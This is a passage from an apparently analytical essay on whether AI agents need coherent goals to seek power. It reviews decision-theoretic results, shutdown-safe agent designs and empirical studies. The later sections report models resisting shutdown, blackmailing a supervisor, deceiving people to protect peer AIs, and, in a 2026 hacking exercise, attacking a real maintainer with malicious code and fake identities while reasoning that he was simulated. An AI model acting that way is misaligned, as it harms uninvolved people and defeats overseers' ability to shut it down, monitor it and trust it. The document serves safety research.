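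|---|---|
| it offers every lottery the second offers, and others | Strict |
| every lottery the second offers lies strictly inside the first's range | Absolute |
| it would offer every lottery the second offers, and others, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| the second's lotteries would lie strictly inside its range after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

To illustrate absolute convergence, suppose there are three outcomes. A poor agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 40 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for each of the others. A rich agent can raise it to 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent each. Being rich gives an agent a better chance of getting whatever it wants, so any agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes would choose to be rich, and would even accept some risk to become rich. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, being rich is worth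 0.8 and being poor 0.4, so it would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of ending up with one of the worthless outcomes instead.

Survival fits the first definition if a living agent can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. Free information also fits it, because an agent can ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power fit the second only if they help with every possible goal. Getting these things usually means giving up something else, so Tarsney expects that real options rarely, if ever, satisfy the first two definitions.

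The third definition yields only weak convergence because the additional lotteries may not change which position any agent chooses. One position might offer a single lottery, which gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If X and Y are swapped in the second position's lotteries, they include the first position's lottery and one more. But every agent takes the first position if it prefers X to Y and the second if it prefers Y to X, and these preferences are equally likely.

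Tarsney proves that no definition of power that ranks every possible position is convergent, even if equally ranked positions need only be equally popular. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent and leave the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest equally good values the first position at 1 and the second at 0.92. An agent that cares about getting only one outcome values them at 0.11 and 0.25. Which position gives more useful power depends on which kind of agent is more common, and the three conditions don't determine that.

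These gaps weaken the prediction least when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximiser, whichever outcome it wants. Expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

The agent must still weigh the risk of seeking power. Suppose gaining absolute power would bring its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt would bring its worst, worth 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.2, it will try whenever the chance of success is above 20 per cent, but if they are worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95 per cent. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be much less informative about agents that live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and nobody can come close to absolute power.

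### Biases that guarantee nothing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and has random desires, but finds weaker tendencies. The agent, called Sia, may care about her actions as well as their results. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to stop calculating to gather resources. Sia's desires are random in the sense that every possible world has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and the value of one world is independent of the value of any other.

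In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however much power one brings. With three or more actions, small biases appear. If the values of worlds follow identical bell curves, Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose two actions each lead to a known world and a third leads to either of two other worlds with equal probability. The third action's expected utility is an average of two random values, so it is less often extreme. It is the best of the three about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for each of the others. Gallow also proves that, when Sia's desires can concern her own actions, each of *n* actions has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being her choice, which is 25 per cent when there are three actions.

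A second bias favours keeping the same desires. Suppose Sia will choose between *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two worlds she likes better, and if she changes them, she gets a third. When the values she assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two-thirds of the time.

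The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, someone offers Sia a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or refuse it in the hope of a better one. With five prizes, the first is her favourite one time in five, so she waits 80 per cent of the time. This isn't the same as a bias towards survival. In another example, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are drawn from bell curves, she is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

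Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Tarsney's main results the agent cares only about final outcomes, so extra options can't make its position worse, whereas Gallow's agent, Sia, may dislike the act of acquiring them. Tarsney accepts that allowing such dislikes would rule out absolute convergence, but suggests that strict convergence might still hold if agents are no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

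### Stable agents and random goals

The four results make different assumptions about the agent's consistency and about how common different goals are.

| Result | Consistency at one moment | Consistency over time | Distribution of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Maximises reward exactly | Keeps one reward function and follows an optimal policy for it | Counts all reshuffles of a reward function equally |
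| Turner and Tadepalli | General theorem: none, only retargetability. Choosers in the table: fixed utilities | No separate condition, but the agent or training process must be able to reach different outcomes | Counts all reshuffles of a setting equally |
| Tarsney | Maximises expected utility | Is certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximising | Unchanged by reshuffling; excludes no range of utilities; almost never values all outcomes equally |
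| Gallow | Maximises expected utility | Sticks to a plan or correctly predicts its later choices; desires change only by its own choice | Same average for every world, symmetric and independent; identical bell curves for some results |

How often Sia waits for a later prize depends heavily on the assumption about time. If she expects tomorrow's desires to be unrelated to today's and cannot commit herself to a plan, she expects her future self to choose the later prize by those unrelated desires. By her present desires, that prize is as likely to be worse than the first as better, so she waits only 50 per cent of the time instead of 80. If her desires are going to change but she doesn't know it, she still waits 80 per cent of the time. An agent's reason to keep its options open comes from expecting to use them for its present goals.

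The assumption about goals affects even perfectly coherent agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reshuffled reward functions may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. Thorstad presses the point with the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives an equally simple value function, but it isn't luck that the person doesn't rob her. Upbringing and learning don't assign values by shuffling them, and neither does training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) raises a related concern about a result for trained agents. Instead of assuming optimality, that result assumes that the agent acquires some goal consistent with its training, which is also an idealisation.

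The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In the Pac-Man example, suppose the game can show death on a red, green or blue screen, and we treat these as three outcomes. With three ways to die and two ways to survive, the average chance of survival falls from 2/3 to 2/5 for every chooser in the table. Thorstad uses the same idea to design an alternative to shutdown called Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reshuffled goals favour entering it. A sensible agent would plausibly see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. But then the number of states a choice leaves open is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including when those are the states it could reach by avoiding shutdown.

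## Which steps of the instrumental convergence argument need coherence

Theorems about random goals can show that power would be useful to most possible agents, but not that any actual agent will seek it. The effects of incoherence are easiest to see if we take Thorstad's three claims separately: that things such as money or survival would help with many goals (Goal Realization), that many agents would probably pursue them (Goal Pursuit), and that these agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

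Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI would disempower humanity only if it gave that outcome much too little weight, or valued something else so highly that the amount it could get outweighed the loss.

Scruples like Thorstad's are coherent, since an agent can satisfy every coherence axiom and still refuse power because taking it would harm others. Incoherence is a separate reason an agent might not seek power, and its effect depends on the kind of incoherence and on which claim in the instrumental convergence argument is being considered.

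| Departure from the ideal | Goal Realization | Goal Pursuit | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic preferences | Holds for whatever the agent ranks consistently | Holds if power is outside the cycle | Weaker, because the agent spends resources going round the cycle |
| Incomplete preferences | Holds where power improves an option by the agent's own ranking | Fails if the agent has no preference between having power and lacking it | Fails in the same cases |
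| Goals that change with context or time | Holds for each goal | Holds within one context or period, and is weaker across them | Much weaker, unless later goals can use earlier gains |
| Different goals in different copies | Holds for each copy | Holds for each copy | Depends on whether one copy can succeed alone or the copies can cooperate |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Holds | Holds unless the decision is close | Weaker, because long plans contain many decisions |

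### From usefulness to pursuit

Goal Realization needs very little coherence, because it concerns goals and the means to them. A key opens a door whether or not the person holding it has consistent plans. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different objection to the claim, which applies to coherent and incoherent agents alike. It points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and argues that neither of the two main kinds of account, one based on probability and one on fit, supports a dangerous form of convergence.

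Cyclic preferences leave an agent without a best outcome to aim for, but they can make it want more resources. Suppose a program that looks after a wall prefers red to blue, blue to green and green to red, and for any given colour prefers more money to less. Each repainting costs $20. A coherent program that wanted a blue wall would spend $20 and stop, whereas this one will always have a use for another $20. If it earns $50 a week and repaints weekly, it also saves $30 a week. The cycle reduces its savings, and whether it can accumulate much depends on how much of its income goes to repainting.

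Whether an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to acquire resources depends on which outcomes it has no preference between. An agent might have no preference between finishing a report and finishing a translation, but prefer doing either one well to doing it badly. Extra computing time would improve both, so the agent has a reason to get some. It would have no such reason if it had no preference between any future with extra computing time and any future without it.

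Inconsistent beliefs affect an agent's actions mainly when a decision is close. Suppose an agent estimates a 60 per cent chance of obtaining a password when it considers the question one way and a 40 per cent chance when it considers it another. If the agent values the password at ten times the effort of trying, it will try on either estimate. If it values the password at only twice the effort, it will try at 60 per cent but not at 40, so its choice depends on how the question came up.

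An agent whose goals change may undo its own work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that earns reward for moving rocks to a goal area. When its reward function changes to favour diamonds, it removes the rocks to make room. If it had spent the first period acquiring a bigger truck instead, the truck would have been just as useful for diamonds. When its goal changes, an agent is least likely to throw away general-purpose resources, so it could accumulate them without planning to.

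Copies of a model can have different goals and still share a reason to acquire resources. Suppose 50 copies want computing power for chess and 50 want it for chemistry. They will never agree on how to use a server, but all 100 have a reason to take one, so their disagreement doesn't help the people who lose the servers. The disagreement helps people more if seizing power requires secrecy and joint action, because a chess copy has little reason to conceal what a chemistry copy is doing unless the two have made a bargain.

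### A plan with fifty steps

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit describes a project that would probably take many steps and meet opposition. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has 50 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of being inconsistent with the rest, and that one inconsistent step ruins the plan. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. If the agent can retry each step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance that a step fails drops to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.9996⁵⁰, or 98 per cent.

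| Assumption | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent inconsistent steps, no retries | 36% |
| 1 per cent inconsistent steps, no retries | 61% |
| 2 per cent, one independent retry per step | 98% |
| 2 per cent, one retry, but half the failures recur | 61% |
| 2 per cent, one independent retry, but the agent notices only 90 per cent of first failures | 89% |
| 2 per cent, one independent retry, but ten of the steps allow none | 80% |

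To reach 98 per cent without retries, the agent would have to make inconsistent steps fifty times less often. Correction may therefore matter more than consistency at each step, and a model that varies a lot between attempts could still carry out long plans if something checks its work.

The lower rows show what the correction depends on. Retrying, like averaging, removes only errors that vary between attempts. If half the failures recur, retrying can at most halve the original failure rate. The agent also has to notice the mistake, which is hard if the mistake was forgetting the goal. And a plan to take power may include steps the agent can't repeat, such as an attempt to copy files that alerts an administrator.

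Perfect consistency can also put an agent at a disadvantage. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Agency and Coherence* imagines a race between an agent that never takes an incoherent step and one that takes an incoherent step 1 per cent of the time but works 1 per cent faster. The faster agent wins whenever it makes no mistake, which is more likely than not for any task of up to 68 steps. As the commenter notes, this calculation no longer applies once the coherent agent can exploit its rival's mistakes.

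Inconsistency gives people some protection against a long plan to seize power, because every step has to go right, but it also exposes them to harmful acts that may need only one lapse. An agent that refuses to do something harmful 99 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of doing it at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

### The timing problem

A long scheme also requires the agent to keep its goal until the end. Omohundro and Bostrom both expected a rational agent to protect its goals from change in order to achieve them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to do this.

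The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. An agent can take every suitable step towards a goal while it has that goal, then stop if it drops the goal. According to Southan and colleagues, such an agent never neglects the means to a goal while it has that goal. They set aside reasons for choosing one end over another, because the instrumental convergence thesis concerns only the choice of means.

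An obvious objection to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that the agent makes its mistake when it decides to abandon the goal. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, a critic adapts an example about Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall painted and knows that it now won't be. The critic considers this an ordinary failure to take a necessary means. Southan and colleagues answer that the rule requiring agents to take necessary means has an exception when the means is the goal itself, because an agent can't still have a goal and also fail to achieve it by abandoning it.

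Another participant puts the disagreement in terms of what an agent maximises. Let *V*₀ be the agent's present values, *V*ₜ its values at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at *t*.

- An agent that maximises the sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) judges the whole future by its present values. It will normally protect them.
- An agent that maximises the sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) judges each moment by the values it will have then. If it could, it would give itself values that are very easy to satisfy.

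Marian would press the button if she were the first kind of agent, but if she were the second kind, she might prefer to start wanting the wall exactly as it is. Southan replies that the argument assumes neither formula. An agent might foresee that its present goal will fail and regard that as irrelevant, because it will no longer have that goal by then.

The dispute seems to be about what it takes to have a goal. Several participants doubt that an end counts as an agent's goal if the agent doesn't care whether it comes about. Southan defines a goal more thinly, as an end that an agent intends to bring about, arguing that a superintelligence may not care about things as humans do. This definition is legitimate, but it narrows the argument's target. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says that the paper doesn't predict what any agent will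 do. So Goal Realization still holds for goal preservation, but Goal Pursuit needs more support than an appeal to instrumental rationality.

Support for the goal-preservation step could come from how the agent plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent can have an instrumental goal of preserving its current reward function if it judges plans by that function and foresees that its later self will follow a changed one. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no such goal, and may move the rocks one week and remove them the next when its reward function changes. Both kinds of agent can be highly competent from day to day.

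Training could also produce goal preservation directly. If developers give an agent a month of work and score the result by the original instructions, an agent that loses interest after a week will score badly, whether or not losing interest is irrational. Southan agrees there could be such reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals, but notes that they apply to particular kinds of system, while the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to cover any likely superintelligence.

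An agent that doesn't guard its goals should be easier to correct. It may also be less inclined to accumulate power, because that power would serve goals it doesn't yet have. But its next goal could be worse than its current one, and one participant in the discussion points out that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks treats such goal drift as a danger in its own right.

### The debate over strong coherence

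Much of the instrumental convergence argument depends on whether advanced AI will have fixed goals. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a post by the LessWrong writer DragonGod, informally defines a strongly coherent system as one whose terminal goals never change. More precisely, its decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod suspects that this is "anti-natural" for intelligent systems, because no human or other animal fits the description and deep learning seems unlikely to produce it. DragonGod describes these views as speculative and holds them with low confidence.

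DragonGod favours shard theory over accounts based on fixed goals. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner (the Turner of the power-seeking theorems) developed the theory, which treats values as influences on decisions. Particular contexts activate these influences, and training strengthens or weakens them. A person may care about friends at dinner and about winning at work without any formula for trading one off against the other. This resembles the finding that language models choose more consistently within one kind of question than across different kinds. DragonGod concludes that instrumental convergence needs rethinking, and that it may take a very different form in such systems, if it appears at all.

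That form could still include seeking power. DragonGod notes that fear, play and friendship helped mammals survive and reproduce, yet mammals seem to value them for their own sake. By the same process, an AI that was repeatedly rewarded after gaining access to more files or computing time might come to value access in itself. It would then seek access without working out that access serves some further goal, so it wouldn't need a single utility function or a long plan. Power-seeking that arises this way skips most of the steps in the argument from coherence to power, and it depends on what training happened to reward.

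According to a reply to the post, values do depend on context, but advanced agents can still be expected to pursue goals. On this view, an agent becomes more coherent as its values conflict less. It will tend to resolve the conflicts it notices, but it won't want to maximise one utility function everywhere, since that would mean overriding values it already has. The philosopher Brian Kim defends a similarly local standard for people. Because psychological research suggests that people often construct their preferences for the decision at hand, his minimal notion of instrumental rationality requires coherence only relative to a particular goal.

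Local coherence may be all that Goal Pursuit needs. Suppose an agent has a week to train a model, and throughout that week it always prefers more computing time and never trades it away for nothing. It has a reason to take spare capacity from other users, even if its preferences about art are cyclic and it will have a different task next week. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require the task to be large enough, and the agent's other values weak enough, for it to take far more than spare capacity. Whether those values carry the right weight depends mostly on their content rather than their coherence.

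Other participants argue that it hardly matters whether the first advanced systems are strongly coherent, because weakly coherent ones might build successors that are. One suggests that it is always possible, even if inefficient, to place a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal. DragonGod answers that people know how to find intelligent systems only through search processes such as training, and can't write a competent utility maximiser to order. That fairly describes current methods, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system could design. The argument about successors also depends on the weakly coherent system wanting such a successor, and an agent that cares about many things would be taking a great risk by handing control to something that cares about only one thing.

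Training is a more immediate source of coherence because it can penalise an agent for undoing its own work. *Agency and Coherence* argues that this pressure is probably weaker when a model trains alone than when it trains among agents that exploit its mistakes, but that the effects would accumulate with enough training.

The kind of training matters too. One commenter on DragonGod's post points out that learning to predict text is a very broad objective, so it shouldn't give a model one narrow goal. Reinforcement learning usually rewards fewer and more specific results. The commenter expects it to sharpen a model's aims, but not necessarily to stop its tendencies from interfering with each other. Training on long tasks should reduce this interference more, because an agent's self-undermining behavior has more time to hurt its results. The agent may become consistent only on tasks like those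 it trained on.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Incoherence can also be deliberate. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), none of the seven models tested complied fully with shutdown requests in every scenario.

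For Thornley, a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories") prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it reliably picks X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

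An agent with a preferential gap between a shorter and a longer life still has no preference between them when the longer life is slightly improved. If the agent were exactly indifferent, any slight improvement to the longer life would give it a reason to resist shutdown. An agent can keep its preferential gaps without falling into money pumps, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to fill them in.

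Developers would produce the gaps by placing the agent in environments where it gets less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before. Its best policy is then to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues have tried this on simple reinforcement-learning agents and report that it works well.

An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be no use as a safeguard. Thornley argues that a competent agent never chooses between a definitely shorter life and a definitely longer one, because whatever it does, it gives some probability to being shut down at every possible time. Resisting only shifts probability from shorter lives to longer ones. A competent agent also won't give up anything to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just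 as someone who doesn't mind which ice cream they get won't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel. The agent will therefore never give up anything to change when it is shut down, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

| Choice | If shut down after one step | If shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
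| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip for both lengths, so it allows shutdown. The argument works whenever resisting makes the agent worse off for at least one length and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, since resistance uses time and energy that the agent could use to make paperclips.

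Under some further conditions, the agent adds up its utilities across the possible lengths and ignores how its choice affects their probabilities. It behaves like someone who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still invest. Suppose the agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. If the short and long lengths count equally, the first option totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

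The agent's preferences over the options it meets in use are complete, because the options in a real choice always cover the same lengths. Its preferences have gaps only in choices it faced in training. An experimenter who offered it realistic options would find no gaps, even though the gaps are the reason it doesn't resist shutdown.

Neutrality also makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it keeps running. It has a 99 per cent chance of continuing to run if it works and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. Working has an expected total of $100 and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not it keeps running. Thornley replies that people could then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. That reply is reasonable when the mistake costs a few dollars, but much less so when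 the reckless act can't be undone.

Neutrality can fail to prevent resistance if the agent treats its survival as evidence of its power. In a variant of the paperclip example, resisting successfully would show the agent that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips in the second step. Resisting is then better for the longer life and worse for the shorter one, so neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley argues that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist with as little effort as possible. In Thornley's figures, such resistance lowers the chance of early shutdown by only 0.01 percentage points.

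A related problem is that the agent may commit itself in advance to resisting shutdown only if it gets good news. Its longer lives would then include more of the good cases, which would raise their average value. In one of Thornley's examples, building a robot that will resist on the agent's behalf raises the average for the longer life from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves the shorter one unchanged, so the agent builds it. Once the news has arrived, good or bad, the agent would no longer give anything up to resist. Thornley expects that such commitments would require the agent to give up a lot and would be fairly easy for people to notice.

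This reversal violates the independence axiom. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) finds a general conflict between independence, certain kinds of incomplete preferences, and the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some prize in the first is better than some prize in the second. Thornley relies on that principle to extend the agent's lack of preference from trajectories to lotteries, and accepts that the agent violates independence. The violation exposes the agent to money pumps, which might give it a reason to change its preferences. Thornley grants the concern but thinks self-modification would be difficult, and that a neutral agent would attempt it with the least effort and therefore in the most visible way.

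In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions such as these impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. Thorstad also questions how badly people need them. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street and still drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would rather keep running won't necessarily resist a request to stop. An earlier theorem of Thornley's implies that the agent will resist, but it assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with its shutdown button. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that minds tampering, but developers would have to make the agent mind enough in every situation, a difficulty that Thornley's design is meant to avoid.

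Giving up a different axiom, continuity, might achieve the same end. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving shutdown instructions strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of finished work could make up for evading one. This violates continuity because the agent would not accept any risk of disobedience, however small, for a better result on its other tasks. The agent would be predictable about shutdown, but it would also sacrifice any amount of useful work to make its compliance even slightly more likely.

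## Observed pursuit of survival and other means by inconsistent models

Language models give forecasts that contradict each other, and their rankings of outcomes have had no detectable effect on how hard they work. Even so, some models evade shutdown, or acquire access and influence that nobody gave them, to finish a task. Researchers have seen this in staged tests and in an attack on real people in July 2026.

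### Resisting shutdown

Thorstad considers Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in large language models* the most comprehensive test so far. By Thorstad's account, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, they told the model that running the command again would trigger a script that shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

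How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. A request to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

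An agent that valued its survival far above obedience would have resisted under all these wordings. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up and concluded that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when the prompt gave shutdown priority. Thorstad reports two further results from the same team, which tested three leading models. The models stopped resisting when the researchers explained that they could comply simply by continuing to request problems, so some may not have understood what compliance required. They also stopped when told that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one, which should have alarmed a model that cared about its own survival.

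These results count against the idea that training has given the models a general wish to survive, which they bring to every task, but not against instrumental convergence, which concerns survival as a means, in this case to finishing a list of maths problems. Pursuing survival as a means requires consistency only for the length of the task. GPT-5 managed this at least 88 per cent of the time under the original wording, although an agent built on it got different results from run to run on many computer tasks.

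Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Researchers at two University of California campuses found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems, according to OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026). The researchers suggested that the models were copying human protectiveness from their training data or had a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). If so, the models were protecting survival for its own sake rather than as a means to another goal. That might cause people just as much trouble, but it would not support the instrumental argument.

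### The July 2026 attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

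*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run. The model submitted a malicious change to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the project did not accept the change, and the institute has found no evidence of harm.

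The institute said its own design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to The Record. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error had left the exercise with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had also assumed they didn't need to forbid manipulating people. The run is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do such things in ordinary use, but better evidence of what it will do to get access it needs when the permitted routes fail.

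### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute replayed the run to test whether Mythos 5 would stop if it knew that its target was real. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results of its actions. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

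About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to say, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" was added, the model attacked in three of 25 runs. As in the shutdown tests, a direct instruction worked far better than information that should have led a considerate agent to the same decision.

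Every replay started with the attack already under way, so the 25 out of 25 result measures how persistent Mythos 5 was once it had begun. The definition of continuing was also broad, since it included preparing for a harmful action as well as attempting one.

Of the six other models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other five (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answer and action, so the finding for Mythos 5.1 and the two GPT models depends on the wording of the question.

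### Beliefs that bend towards the task

A gap between judgement and action doesn't necessarily violate the coherence axioms. An agent that says an attack would hurt someone and then attacks may want the protected data more than it wants to avoid the harm, in which case its preferences are bad but consistent. The model's reasoning during the attacks suggests a different explanation.

Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the models may have been capable of sound judgement about harm but not used it.

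When harm did come up, Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that its target was simulated. It argued that the maintainer must be a planted character because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. It treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although it was itself released in June 2026. It also reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, that no other route worked, and that the designers must therefore control the maintainer. This was circular, because Mythos 5 was assuming that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

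Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason and found them in the answers of every model they compared, most often in those of Mythos 5. All of these reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had come from general confusion, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. In the 25 replays with all the clarifications, the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn. The further it got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence did not support this. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model complete its task, but they lack the training information needed to confirm this.

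In these replays, Mythos 5 kept pursuing the task while its statements about the maintainer changed, and the changes removed a reason to stop. Inconsistent beliefs of this kind can help an agent persist, which complicates the argument that incoherence weakens long plans.

They may also make its behaviour harder to catch. In an earlier review of separate incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been reckless in narrowly pursuing a task. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed one of those incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In its assessment of the July attack, Anthropic calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description fits the fake accounts, which the model used to deceive the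 maintainer. It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 was also misrepresenting its own beliefs about the maintainer, because those beliefs seem to have depended on what it was doing at the time.

### A hundred other exercises

To see whether the July attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it chose not to.

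| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
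| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last two rows show why a rate of zero can be misleading. Opus 5.5 held back mainly because it considered an attack wrong or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 did so mainly because it expected an attack to fail. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might attack more often. The 8 per cent rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for more text in 153 of 200 runs.

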